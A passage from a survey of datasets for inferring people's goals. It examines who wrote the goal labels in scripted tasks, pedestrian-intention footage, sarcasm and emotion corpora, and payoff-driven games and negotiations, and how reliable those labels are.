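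Acting out a script makes the label certain but changes the behavior. A participant who knows the next step has little reason to hesitate, open the wrong cupboard or forget what she came for. Quality control then removes much of the hesitation and mistakes that remain. The participants recorded 264 hours of video, of which 155 passed a first review, and cutting the clips down to the parts that followed the script left 29. The human scores come from clips on which the raters agreed almost perfectly about the item and the relevant stretch of video, so the scores probably overstate how well people would do on ordinary life. The participant also may not have the goal, since someone who knows that styrofoam doesn't go in the bin can act out the same scene.

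Pretending to have a goal is harder when the task is to find an object. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *COCO-Search18 fixation dataset for predicting goal-directed attention control*, recorded the eye movements of 10 people who looked for objects from 18 categories, such as clocks, forks and stop signs, in 6,202 photographs. They collected about 300,000 fixations, the points at which the eye pauses. *Target Features Affect Visual Search, A Study of Eye Fixations* (2022) describes the procedure. Participants first saw the name of the category with example pictures, and a red X through objects that didn't count. They then looked at each photograph and pressed one trigger if it contained the object and another if it didn't. Half of the photographs didn't contain it, so someone who wasn't searching would be right only about half the time. The participants' answers therefore help check whether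 they adopted the goal.

*Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used these data to fit an IRL model. One network generates eye movements, and a second is trained to distinguish them from human ones. The second network's output serves as the reward. The same approach had worked on the smaller dataset from *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which the targets were microwaves and clocks. Both models receive the target and predict the gaze. To test goal inference, a researcher would hide the target and have a method identify it from the gaze. A random guess among 18 categories would be right about 6% of the time.

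Ten people looking at 6,202 photographs makes 62,020 viewings of about five fixations each, which is enough to search each photograph for one target but far too few for all 18. A method could therefore learn which target goes with which kind of photograph and ignore the eye movements, so its score should be compared with that of a baseline that sees only the photograph. The photographs without the target are the more informative half, because the gaze can't settle on the target.

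*Through the Looking Glass*, a 2026 paper on eye tracking and language models, notes that people behave more spontaneously without this control, when they look at pictures freely, but that researchers then know less about their motives. *Differential effects of free viewing and goal-directed search on visual attention* trained a network to distinguish free viewing from searching, the coarsest form of goal recognition.

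*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboReel, a set of 2,000 videos of hand movements in which six people perform ten assigned tabletop tasks. The dataset was made to train robots, but its task list also suits a small goal-recognition test. One task is to close a drawer, and another is to put a toy in a drawer and close it, so the last seconds of the two look much alike. Half of the videos include unrelated objects on the table, so a tester can check whether a method tracks the hands or only detects which objects are present.

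### Labels written by observers

Researchers who want unscripted behavior usually film people first and label the goals later. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran et al., 2025) uses videos from Ego4D, a collection that people filmed with wearable cameras during everyday activities. Human narrators had already described the actions in short, timed sentences. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the narration of a whole five-minute clip and told it to choose an interesting moment and state the wearer's goal from then on. This statement became the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote the wrong answers using only the narration up to that moment.

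The benchmark has 351 questions about goals, each with three options. The four people who tried a sample got close to 90% right, and most models exceeded 80% when they had enough of the preceding video or narration. On questions about what the wearer believed, people scored 70% and the best models just over 50%. Guessing would score 25% on these questions.

Nobody asked the camera wearers what they were doing. GPT-4-Turbo inferred their goals with access to what happened next, which is useful evidence. A woman who picks up shears and then trims a hedge for two minutes was probably going to trim the hedge. But if the phone rings and she goes inside, the same procedure may label her goal as answering the phone at a moment when she still intended to trim the hedge. GPT-4-Turbo was also among the models tested, so part of its score measures agreement with its own earlier labels. Li and colleagues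 kept only questions whose answers a viewer could infer from the video up to that moment, which excludes goals that people pursue without showing them. They acknowledge that wearers can have several beliefs at once and that a single correct answer is "sometimes rigid".

Makers of driverless cars have paid for many labels of this kind, because a car has to estimate whether a person at the curb wants to cross. The best-known collection, Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE), contains 1,842 pedestrians in six hours of driving footage, according to *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021). *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes that all the footage was shot in Toronto in clear weather.

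Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, explain that the labels come from viewers who watched each pedestrian up to a critical point and said whether the person wanted to cross the street. Each label is the average of the viewers' answers, between 0 and 1. Rasouli and Kotseruba state that these labels are "not ground truth per se" but an estimate of the pedestrian's intention. A label of 0.5 means that viewers disagreed, which may happen even when the pedestrian had no doubt, for example because she had her back to the camera.

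For 1,285 of the pedestrians, viewers mostly thought the person wanted to cross, but only 499 pedestrians in a slightly smaller set crossed in front of the car. Others may have waited for a gap, crossed behind the car or given up. A dataset that used the crossing as the label would have counted all of them as people who didn't want to cross. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, singles out PIE for labeling the intention to cross separately from the act. JAAD, an older dataset by the same group, assigned "no intention" to bystanders and "intention" to everyone else without asking viewers. Rasouli and Kotseruba refused to use those labels because the labels were obviously biased.

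Accuracy scores on PIE are easy to misread, even as a measure of agreement with viewers. Rasouli and Kotseruba divided the labels into "wants to cross", "unsure" and "doesn't want to cross". The most accurate of their four models was right on 76% of the test samples. But viewers thought the person wanted to cross in 75% of these samples, so a program that always gives that answer would do almost as well. When the three labels count equally, the models scored between 41% and 45%, compared with 33% for chance.

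Later collections add detail, but their labels still come from observers. *PSI* (2021) had between 9 and 24 people judge each of 196 encounters frame by frame and explain every change in their estimate. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) added reasons to PIE, which annotators picked from a list the researchers drew up after viewing the scenes. In both, the reasons are onlookers' theories about the pedestrian. *LOKI* (2021) annotates recorded traffic with frame-by-frame intention labels for vehicles as well as pedestrians, and includes camera images and laser distance measurements. It covers more kinds of weather, road and light than PIE.

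### When the endpoint becomes the goal

A cheaper method labels goals without viewers. The inD dataset shows road users at German intersections, filmed from a drone, and rounD shows traffic at German roundabouts. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) tested a goal recognizer on the pedestrians from inD and the vehicles from rounD. They used a clustering program to group the last recorded positions of the paths. Where at least five paths ended within about 3.5 meters of one another, the center of the group became a candidate goal. No one had recorded what the road users wanted, so the only "true" goal available for a path is the group where it ended.

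If a driver wants the second exit but takes the third because a truck is in the way, her goal is labeled "third exit". A method that correctly inferred the second exit from her lane and speed gets no credit. Because these labels record where people ended up, everyone counts as having reached their goal, and missed exits and changes of mind can't appear in the data. A path may also end because the pedestrian walked out of the drone's view, in which case the "goal" is a spot at the edge of the picture. Destinations that only one or two people chose are left off the list of possible goals.

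The test is still not trivial, because the recognizer is given only the beginning of the path. WoRD ranked the correct goal first at 71.3% of moments for vehicles and 65.7% for pedestrians. It was highly confident in a wrong goal at 14.1% and 17.0% of moments, respectively, while a standard classifier made that error about half the time. These are good results for forecasting where someone will go, which is what a driverless car needs. They don't show that WoRD infers what people want, because the label contains no information about that beyond the path itself.

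Anschel and Keren also ran simulations in which a program set the goal, so they could test the methods with the true goal removed from the list of candidates. WoRD assigned at least 90% confidence to a wrong goal in 3% of episodes, while a rival method did so in every episode. The recordings of real traffic don't allow the same test for purposes outside the list, such as a walk around the block.

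Labels that depend on the outcome can also be added to datasets whose original labels were better. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* used PIE's intention and crossing annotations to expand "standing" and "walking" into seven categories, including "going towards (the crossing point)". Giving a method such a category as input may reveal what the pedestrian did later. *PCICF* (2025) relabeled PIE by where people started, where they ended and which way they crossed, and correctly describes the result as crossing events.

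### How often observers get the author wrong

To measure how much an observer's label differs from the person's own, researchers need both labels for the same behavior. The best evidence comes from writing, because writers are easier to reach than pedestrians. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted at least two days earlier. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely. A linguist removed tweets with unconvincing explanations, leaving 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. For the test portion, three people of the same gender and country judged each tweet, and their majority vote became the observer label.

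| | Observers: sarcastic | Observers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Observers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30%. Of the 111 tweets they took for sarcasm, 50 were meant sincerely, or 45%. (The counts add up to about half of what the published test file should hold, so the exact percentages may not describe all of it.)

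Overall, the observers agreed with the authors on 83% of the tweets, which sounds respectable until one notices that calling every tweet sincere would give 81%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Given how often each side said "sarcastic", chance alone would produce agreement on 66% of the tweets, so kappa is

(0.834 − 0.660) ÷ (1 − 0.660) = 0.51.

Each pair of observers agreed less than this, with kappas of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.36. The majority vote probably did better because it canceled some individual errors, which is a good reason to collect several judgments when only observers are available.

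The 45% depends on how common sarcasm is. In this sample, 19% of the tweets were sarcastic, and observers recognized 70% of those but wrongly suspected 13% of the sincere tweets. If they kept those rates in ordinary talk, where about one remark in ten is sarcastic, 63% of the remarks they labeled sarcastic would be sincere. So observers' labels become less trustworthy as the goal they are looking for becomes rarer, even if the observers are just as perceptive.

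Methods trained on observers' labels have the same problem. Oprea and Magdy tested sarcasm detectors that had reached F1 scores of up to 0.874 on datasets labeled by hashtag or by observers. After training on the writers' own labels, none scored above 0.364, while human observers scored 0.616. The datasets differ in many ways besides the label, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the label alone.

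Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, come closer to isolating it. Their participants typed replies to a fictional friend or colleague, then rated how sarcastic each reply had been after they had written the last one. Other people rated the same 7,040 replies. The writers called 31% of them sarcastic and the observers 34%. Despite these similar totals, all three language models that Jang and Frassinelli trained predicted the observers' labels better than the writers', with scores of 0.72 or 0.73 against 0.67 or 0.68 when the models also saw the situation. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that the models, like onlookers, have no access to the speaker's motives. The observers' labels may also be less noisy because they pool several ratings. Either way, a method will look better at finding what people meant if the benchmark uses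 observers' labels instead of the writers' own.

The gap widens with more categories. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or "neutral". Six annotators and five language models also labeled each post. Three of the annotators shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

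| Who labeled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Agreement with the authors' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Annotators similar to the author did slightly better than dissimilar ones. The models did better because they found more of the emotions the authors had marked, but the emotions they chose were no more likely to be right than those chosen by similar annotators. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked love, excitement and optimism. A stranger would be unlikely to guess all three.

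Some of the disagreement comes from the categories, since a reader who marks "joy" where the author marked "excitement" gets no credit. The authors' own labels may also contribute. Many authors chose "neutral" for posts with obvious signs of emotion, and the researchers kept these labels because no outside evidence could show what the author had felt.

### From words to actions

The percentages from iSarcasm should not be applied to data on pedestrians or cooks. Sarcasm and emotion are not goals in the sense of outcomes that someone is trying to bring about. Sarcasm is also unusually hard to recognize, because the speaker's words differ from the message, and a reader of a tweet can't see the speaker's face or hear their tone of voice. Physical actions are open to fewer interpretations. A person who fills a kettle and switches it on almost certainly wants hot water.

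Observers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the person, as they were on some of the assigned phone tasks, and that much does carry over. For PIE and similar datasets, nobody knows how large the gap is between viewers' judgments and people's actual intentions, and the recordings alone can't provide an estimate. Measuring it would take a study in which researchers film people at a crossing, stop them a moment later, ask what they had meant to do, and compare the answers with viewers' judgments.

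The gap is probably wider for the purpose behind an action, since someone watching a man cross the street can't tell whether he is going to the pharmacy or avoiding a neighbor.

### How to find out who wrote a label

Phrases such as "ground truth" and "annotated with intentions" don't show where a label came from, but a reader can usually find out in a few steps.

1. Look in the data section for the person or program that produced the label. If the sentence leaves this out ("goals were extracted"), look in the appendix for annotation instructions, prompts or clustering settings. EgoToM's prompts and WoRD's clustering settings are both in the appendix.
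2. Establish when the label was written: before the behavior, during it, or afterwards. If afterwards, check whether the writer knew how things turned out.
3. List what the writer had seen and compare it with what the method under test will see. A script or the person's own memory is additional evidence. A later part of the same video is additional evidence about the outcome, which may differ from the goal.
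4. Find out which recordings or labels the researchers removed or changed, and whether they did so because the behavior didn't fit the label.
5. If the data come from an older dataset, repeat the steps for that one, since the labels may have changed hands.

When a paper is vague about its goal labels, it helps to ask whether two people who make the same movements but want different things could receive different labels. Under WAGIBench's procedure they could, because they could have different scripts. In iSarcasm, two authors of the same sentence could label it differently. In PIE, inD and rounD, the two people would receive identical labels, so these datasets can't show whether a method tells them apart.

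The table applies these steps to the main datasets. Where the last column refers to the makers, readers will need to ask them for the current terms before using the data.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the label, and when | What the writer had to go on | Publication and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGIBench | 3,477 clips, 348 participants | Scriptwriters before; raters filled in details after | The script, then the clip | Meta, 2025; GitHub; participants consented to public release |
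| COCO-Search18 | About 300,000 fixations, 10 participants | Researchers, before | Their own instruction | *Scientific Reports*, 2021; public |
| RoboReel | 2,000 videos, 6 participants | Researchers, before | Their own task list | 2026; project website |
| EgoToM | 351 goal questions; 785 clips across all question types | GPT-4-Turbo, after | Narration of the whole clip, including what came later | Meta, 2025; GitHub; videos from Ego4D |
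| PIE | 1,842 pedestrians | Viewers, after | Video up to a critical point | 2019; openly available from York University, Canada |
| LOKI | Pedestrians and vehicles in varied traffic | Annotators, after | Recorded traffic | 2021; ask the makers |
| inD and rounD, as used for WoRD | Pedestrians at four intersections, vehicles at three roundabouts | Clustering program, after | Where the paths ended | IEEE conferences, 2020; ask the makers |
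| iSarcasm | 4,484 tweets | The authors, at least two days after | Their own memory and the tweet | ACL, 2020; tweet IDs and labels on GitHub; texts free for research under a privacy agreement |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (Jang and Frassinelli) | 7,040 replies, 188 authors | The authors, in the same session; separately, observers | Memory and the reply; for observers, the situation and the reply | 2024; full data on GitHub |
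| Emotion posts (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | 729 posts, 123 authors | The authors, up to a year after; separately, observers and models | Memory and the post; for the others, the post | 2025; ask the makers |

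## Games and negotiations in which payoffs set the goal

Paying participants for certain outcomes gives them a reason to care about those outcomes, which instructions alone do little to provide. Games suit this approach because the rules define every outcome and the scoring assigns each one a number. If the players want a high score, the researcher knows how they rank the outcomes before anyone makes a move.

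### Induced value theory

To test theories of markets, the economist Vernon Smith needed to know what the traders wanted. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) sets out a theory of how a researcher can control this, which he extended in 1982. The researcher takes an object that is worthless in itself and "induces" a value by promising to pay traders for it.

Suppose a researcher promises a buyer $5 for the first token she brings back, $3 for the second and $1 for the third, and each token costs her $2. She gains $3 on the first and $1 on the second but would lose $1 on the third, so she buys two. The researcher can predict this without knowing how much she needs the money.

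Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the general argument. Let R(q) be the payment for q tokens, p the price of a token, and U the satisfaction that the buyer gets from an amount of money. She chooses q to maximize U(R(q) − p × q). At the best quantity,

U′ × (R′(q) − p) = 0,

where the prime marks a rate of change. If more money is always better, U′ is greater than zero, and the equation reduces to R′(q) = p. The buyer's private feelings about money drop out.

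Attitudes toward risk matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. Offered $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10, two people who both want more money may choose differently. A payoff therefore determines how someone ranks outcomes but not how she feels about risk. Negotiations involve such risk because a negotiator takes a chance every time she refuses an offer.

The theory requires four conditions. *Nonsatiation* means the participant always prefers more of the reward to less. Money usually meets this condition, but players can tire of collecting points. *Salience* means the reward depends on the outcome in a way the participant understands. A flat fee is not salient because it stays the same whatever the outcome.

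*Dominance* means that the reward outweighs everything else the participant cares about in the task, including the effort. It fails when the task is tedious and the stakes are small. Smith admits that researchers can't observe how burdensome participants find thinking and acting, so they know how much an outcome pays but not its net value to the participant. In two of his auction experiments, he paid traders 5 cents per trade on top of their profit, so that a break-even trade was still worth making.

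*Privacy* means that participants know only their own payoffs. If they knew each other's, envy or generosity could change what an outcome is worth to them. In a negotiation, privacy ends when the players start telling each other what they want.

### Motives that people bring with them

In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy objects that pay adds a motive without removing the ones participants already have. These motives can interact. In an experiment that Gneezy ran with Aldo Rustichini, people who received a small payment for answering IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing, perhaps because low pay suggests that a task is unimportant. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other rejects it, both get nothing, yet players often give up money to reject an unfair split. Gneezy also cites a review of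 74 studies, which most often found that pay did not change average performance, although it did bring answers closer to the best one.

Smith had already conceded that participants may care about the process, about the result for its own sake and about other people's rewards. An experimenter can still reply that a test of value inference needs a known difference between participants, even if pay isn't their only motive. If a computer randomly decides which players earn most for water, people who like water in real life will be about equally common among those players and the rest. A method that recovers the assigned priorities more often than chance must then be detecting the effect of the assignment.

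This reply works for groups of players, but it does not show that any individual player wanted only the payoff. It also requires the payoff to have some effect on behavior, because a bonus that nobody cares about cannot be inferred from what the players do.

### Deal or No Deal

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Two workers see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and exchange written messages to agree on who gets what. Each worker has a private list of what the items are worth to them, and the values add up to 10. Every item is worth something to at least one worker and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. If they give up or record different agreements, both score zero. Negotiations average between six and seven messages of about eight words each.

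The private list is an unusually precise goal label, and the number of possible lists is small. Take an invented pool of one book, two hats and three balls. There are only 14 ways to give these items whole-number values that add up to 10. Here are two of them:

| | Book (1) | Each hat (2) | Each ball (3) | Book and both hats together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| List B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

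A player's partner offers her the book and both hats and asks for the balls, and she refuses. With list A, the offer would have given her all 10 points, and no counteroffer could improve on that. With list B, it would have given her only 1 point, so refusing makes sense. Her refusal therefore rules out list A and the other five lists on which the balls are worth nothing, leaving eight lists, including B.

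Real players make mistakes, so a method should make list A less probable instead of striking it out. Suppose that a player who refuses can expect to end up with 6 points, the average score in the dataset. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 0.5, a player with list A would refuse 10 points with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2)), or 0.119. A player with list B would refuse 1 point with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 0.924. If the two lists were equally likely at first, the probability of list B is now

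0.924 ÷ (0.924 + 0.119) = 0.89.

Refusing a less generous offer is weaker evidence of the player's list. An offer of only the two hats is worth 6 points on list A and nothing on list B. The player would refuse it half the time with list A and 95% of the time with list B, so a refusal raises the probability of list B only to 66%. If a player with list A resents getting two items out of six, she may refuse just as readily as one with list B, and then her refusal is no evidence of which list she has.

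A tester should also hide the partner's list from the method, because it can reveal what the player values. Every item is worth something to at least one of the two, so if hats are worth nothing to the partner, they must be worth something to the player.

Whether the points were the players' goal depends partly on the pay. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents per negotiation and a bonus of 5 cents for "maximal scores", which presumably means 10 out of 10. A player who improved her result from 4 points to 9 earned nothing extra, so below the maximum the bonus fails the salience condition. The bonus can even favor the choice that yields fewer points on average. Suppose a player can accept 7 points or hold out for a 30% chance of 10, with no deal otherwise. Holding out yields only 3 points on average, but a player who wants money should still do it, because it earns an average bonus of 1.5 cents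 and accepting earns none.

The on-screen instruction, "Try hard to get as many points as you can!", is better support for the labels. It made the point values an assigned goal, and a perfect score earned a prize. Players evidently followed the instruction to some extent, since they averaged 6.0 points and would have averaged 5 by tossing a coin for each item. If the 6.0 average counts failed negotiations as zero, the average for completed deals was about 7.5.

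Lewis and colleagues later had people negotiate with computer programs that they believed were human. The toughest program reached a deal in 57% of negotiations, compared with 80% between people. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often preferred walking away with zero points to giving in. Zero is the worst possible score, so a method that takes the label as the person's true goal must treat walking away as a mistake, even though the person may have meant to do it.

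### CaSiNo and its made-to-order reasons

Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) complain in *CaSiNo* that most Deal or No Deal dialogues are little more than an exchange of offers. Their corpus has 1,030 negotiations in which two people play campsite neighbors and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player gets a random order of priority for the three goods. A package of the top-priority good is worth 5 points, the second 4 and the last 3, so a player who got everything would score 36.

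Players received $2 for about 20 minutes, plus 8.33 cents per point. Because the bonus rises with every point, it meets the salience condition. Dominance is less certain because trading a bottom-priority package for a top-priority one gains only 17 cents, which some players may have been willing to give up to be agreeable.

Before negotiating, players had to write a reason for each priority the draw had assigned them. One player whose top priority was water wrote that the group liked to go on runs. This may be true, since many players drew on their own camping trips, but the player wrote it to justify a priority that had already been assigned. If a method infers from the chat that this player wants water most, the label can confirm it, but nothing in the corpus can confirm an inference that the player values fitness. CaSiNo shows how readily people produce plausible reasons for goals they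 were assigned, which is a warning for any dataset that treats rationales as evidence of why people acted.

The same player's partner ranked food first, firewood second and water last, but opened by asking for firewood and later accepted all three packages of firewood and two of food. A method that took either the first request or the largest share as the top priority would wrongly pick firewood. The deal was still nearly ideal, giving the two players 19 and 22 points out of a possible combined 42. Chawla and colleagues had shown all players a training video that recommends starting with high offers, so opening demands in this corpus partly reflect coaching.

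Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, because only six orders of priority are possible. A tester should withhold the reasons players wrote beforehand, because the priorities are explicit in them. The priorities are often explicit in the chat too, so a test of inference from choices alone should use only the offers and the replies to them. The 846 participants averaged 2.4 negotiations each, so each person's negotiations should all go in either the training data or the test data.

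After each negotiation, players rated their satisfaction with the result. In the 396 negotiations that Chawla and colleagues analyzed, the correlation between points and satisfaction was 0.376, so points account for about 14% of the variation in satisfaction. Some players scored badly but were satisfied because they found the other side's reasons convincing. The corpus also includes a questionnaire that classifies players as cooperative or individualistic, which a tester can use to check whether a method fails mainly on people who care about their partner's result.

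### Overcooked

In Overcooked, a video game set in a kitchen, the players share a score. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it onto a plate and deliver it. Researchers use a simplified version to study how AI systems cooperate with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

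Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded pairs of people playing under different objectives. In 20 games, both players had the standard objective of delivering as many soups as possible. In five others, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player didn't know this. The researchers also recorded 20 games in each of two other kitchens, where a soup made only of tomatoes counted double. They told one player about this rule and told the other only that some information was missing.

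These variations suit a test of goal recognition because the available moves stay the same while the goals differ. The tomato games also show that a payoff sets the goal only for a player who knows about it. A player who kept fetching onions may have cared about the score as much as her partner did. A tester who labels both players with the scoring rule gives the wrong goal for the player who didn't know about the payoff.

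A shared task also makes single actions harder to interpret, since a player who stands still may be waiting for her partner to bring a plate. And with so few games, any accuracy figure will be imprecise. More recent studies have used larger groups. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recruited 73 people to play with AI partners and paid them an average of $19.46 an hour. Hourly pay gives people a reason to take part, but it doesn't reward them for delivering more soups.

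### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes and reanalyzes two public datasets of people steering through simulated traffic under an explicit scoring rule. In the highway task, 47 people drove past 35 other cars on a three-lane road, over a total of 4,089 rounds. Players earn points at a rate that rises with the square of their speed, from 36 points a second at 60 units per second to 144 at the top speed of 120. A crash deducts 200 points and ends the round. A player who overtakes every other car gets a bonus for the time left.

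Players crashed in 72.4% of the rounds and overtook everyone in 16.0%. The scoring rule suggests that they crashed because they were taking risks to score more. The crash penalty equals about 1.4 seconds of driving at top speed, so risky driving can raise a player's score, even though a crash also forfeits whatever the player could have earned with the remaining fuel. A method that treated the outcome as the goal would instead conclude that most players wanted to crash.

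A tester still has to check which scoring rule the players saw. The on-screen bonus for overtaking everyone was 36 points per remaining second, but the published code awards 144. Anyone who copies the reward from the code will judge the players against a bonus four times as large as the one they were shown.

In the crosswalk task, 52 people guided a figure across several roads in 5,803 rounds of up to 30 seconds. The experimenters told them to reach the top of the map as quickly as possible. Participants earned 5 points for each step forward and 50 for each second left at the end, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for colliding with a green, yellow or red car. They took a ten-question quiz on the rules before playing, and an experimenter went over any wrong answers. The quiz is direct evidence that participants understood the payoff, which salience requires.

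Participants could also earn a bonus of up to about $3.60 for their score, or roughly 3 cents a round for a typical participant, who played about 112 rounds. They played for 40 minutes regardless of how many rounds they completed, and the screen showed the score for the current round, the best score and the total. Someone who wants the highest total has more reason to hurry than someone who wants a good result in each round, because finishing a round sooner leaves more time for others. "The score" is therefore a slightly ambiguous goal, even though the task is well documented.

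### What reward inference has recovered from people

Hong and colleagues, whose 2022 work on inaccurate models of people was discussed earlier, also tested reward inference on human play. Ten people, including members of the researchers' laboratory, played Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The only number to infer in the reward was the pad's horizontal position, which the researchers already knew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled piloting would probably place the pad too close to the middle.

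Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it in place of the human player. They then inferred the pad's position under a range of assumptions about the player, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation program itself. The closer the assumed player was to the imitation program, the smaller the error in the inferred position. Slightly wrong assumptions never led to large errors, as their more optimistic theorem predicts. The experiment shows that an accurate model of people's errors helps. But they could build the imitation program only because they knew the goal of the people in the recordings, so the experiment does not show how to get such a model when people's goals are unknown.

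Kim and colleagues used a more ambitious method on the two traffic tasks, which infers a whole reward function and estimates how far ahead a person plans in each situation. They measured how often players took the action to which the method assigned the highest probability, using rounds kept out of training.

| Method | Crosswalk | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with variable foresight (Kim and colleagues) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
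| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly helped, but imitation did better on both tasks. On the highway, players did nothing at 79.4% of the moments tested, so a program that always answers "nothing" would match the best score in the table.

These figures measure only prediction. Kim and colleagues could have checked the inferred reward directly against the scoring rule, but they instead compare the rewards that two IRL methods produce, finding correlations of about 0.75 on the crosswalk and 0.86 on the highway. These correlations show that the methods are consistent with each other, not that either is right, and the researchers state that they do not treat the inferred reward as ground truth. They also added a penalty for collisions during training, which supplied part of the reward the methods were meant to infer.

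One of their results does suggest that the method separates what players want from what they do. The inferred reward favored stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of crosswalk situation, as the scoring rule does, although players waited more often in six of them. With the public data, a tester could remove the built-in penalties and see whether a method infers that hitting a red car is worse than hitting a green one. The test should compare rankings or ratios, not absolute sizes.

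Later work on economic games tries to infer how much players care about what others get, which the payoffs don't specify. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used a version of the dictator game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players and the other has no say. They drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. This variety matters because a game with a fixed total can't separate generosity from a dislike of inequality, since whatever one player gives away also narrows the gap.

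Stanley and colleagues' Bayesian method recovered the preferences of simulated players more accurately as it observed more choices. In a second test, people predicted the choices of artificial players whose preferences the researchers had fixed, and the method described these predictions better than rival methods did. Like the maze study by Baker and colleagues, this test shows that the method's inferences resemble those of human observers. The researchers also applied the method to real people's choices. They estimate that most people put some weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own, and that people mind being ahead more than being behind. Nobody knows these people's true weights, so only the simulation tests whether the method recovers preferences correctly.

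The nine-to-one ratio is fairly encouraging for researchers who rely on payoffs because, taken alone, it means that a player would give up a point only if a stranger gained more than nine. But the dictator game excludes bargaining and retaliation by design, so the ratio doesn't measure the resentment that made people walk away from a stubborn negotiator.

### Why a score is weaker evidence than it looks

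Players with different motives can earn the same score, so a score doesn't prove what a player wanted. Smith points out that enjoyment reinforces the payoff if it rises with the score. Enjoyment that comes from something else makes the score a less reliable sign of the player's goal. One highway player may drive at full speed for the points and another for the thrill of squeezing between cars, and both will score and crash about equally often. If the rules changed to reward slow driving, only the first would slow down.

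Many players also want to finish early, and the pay can encourage this. Suppose one Deal or No Deal worker accepts the first offer and finishes in two minutes, earning 15 cents, or $4.50 an hour. Another bargains for four minutes and wins the bonus, earning 20 cents, or $3.00 an hour. A worker who wants money may therefore do best by caring little about the points. Chawla and colleagues limited this problem in CaSiNo by requiring at least ten messages.

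In a negotiation, the score also depends on the partner. A player who barely tries may get more points from a generous partner than a player who tries hard gets from a stubborn one. In 23% of the completed deals in Deal or No Deal, the players could have raised one side's score without lowering the other's. They may have been in a hurry, misunderstood each other, or not cared enough to look for a better deal, and we can't tell which from the score.

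As with assigned tasks, a method gets no credit for detecting these other motives. A tester can partly address this problem by comparing players who faced the same items with different private lists, or the same kitchen with different objectives. The payoff causes the differences between such groups, whatever else the players wanted. To learn what else a particular player wanted, a researcher has to ask her, as the makers of some other games do.

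| Dataset | Size | Participants | Payoff | Publication and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 5,808 negotiations | Mechanical Turk workers in the US | Private item values; 15 cents, plus 5 cents for a maximal score | Facebook AI Research, 2017; public on GitHub |
| CaSiNo | 1,030 negotiations | 846 Mechanical Turk workers in the US | Random priorities; $2, plus 8.33 cents per point | 2021; anonymized data on GitHub |
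| Overcooked (Hong, Levine and Dragan) | 20 standard games, 5 with a side task, 40 with a tomato bonus | Pairs of people | Soups delivered, with extra rewards in some games | UC Berkeley, 2023; ask the makers |
| Highway task | 4,089 rounds | 47 people | Speed and overtaking, minus a crash penalty | 2024; public on GitHub |
| Crosswalk task | 5,803 rounds | 52 people | Progress and time left, minus collision penalties; bonus of up to about $3.60 | 2026; public on GitHub |
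| Lunar Lander recordings | Pooled games at three pad positions | 10 people | Landing safely on the pad | UC Berkeley, 2022; ask the makers |
| Dictator games (Stanley and colleagues) | Repeated choices from 625 possible games | People paired with each other or with artificial players | Random payoffs from 1 to 5 for each player | 2025; ask the makers |

As with the computer task logs, users should check each repository for a licence.

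## Games in which players report their own goals

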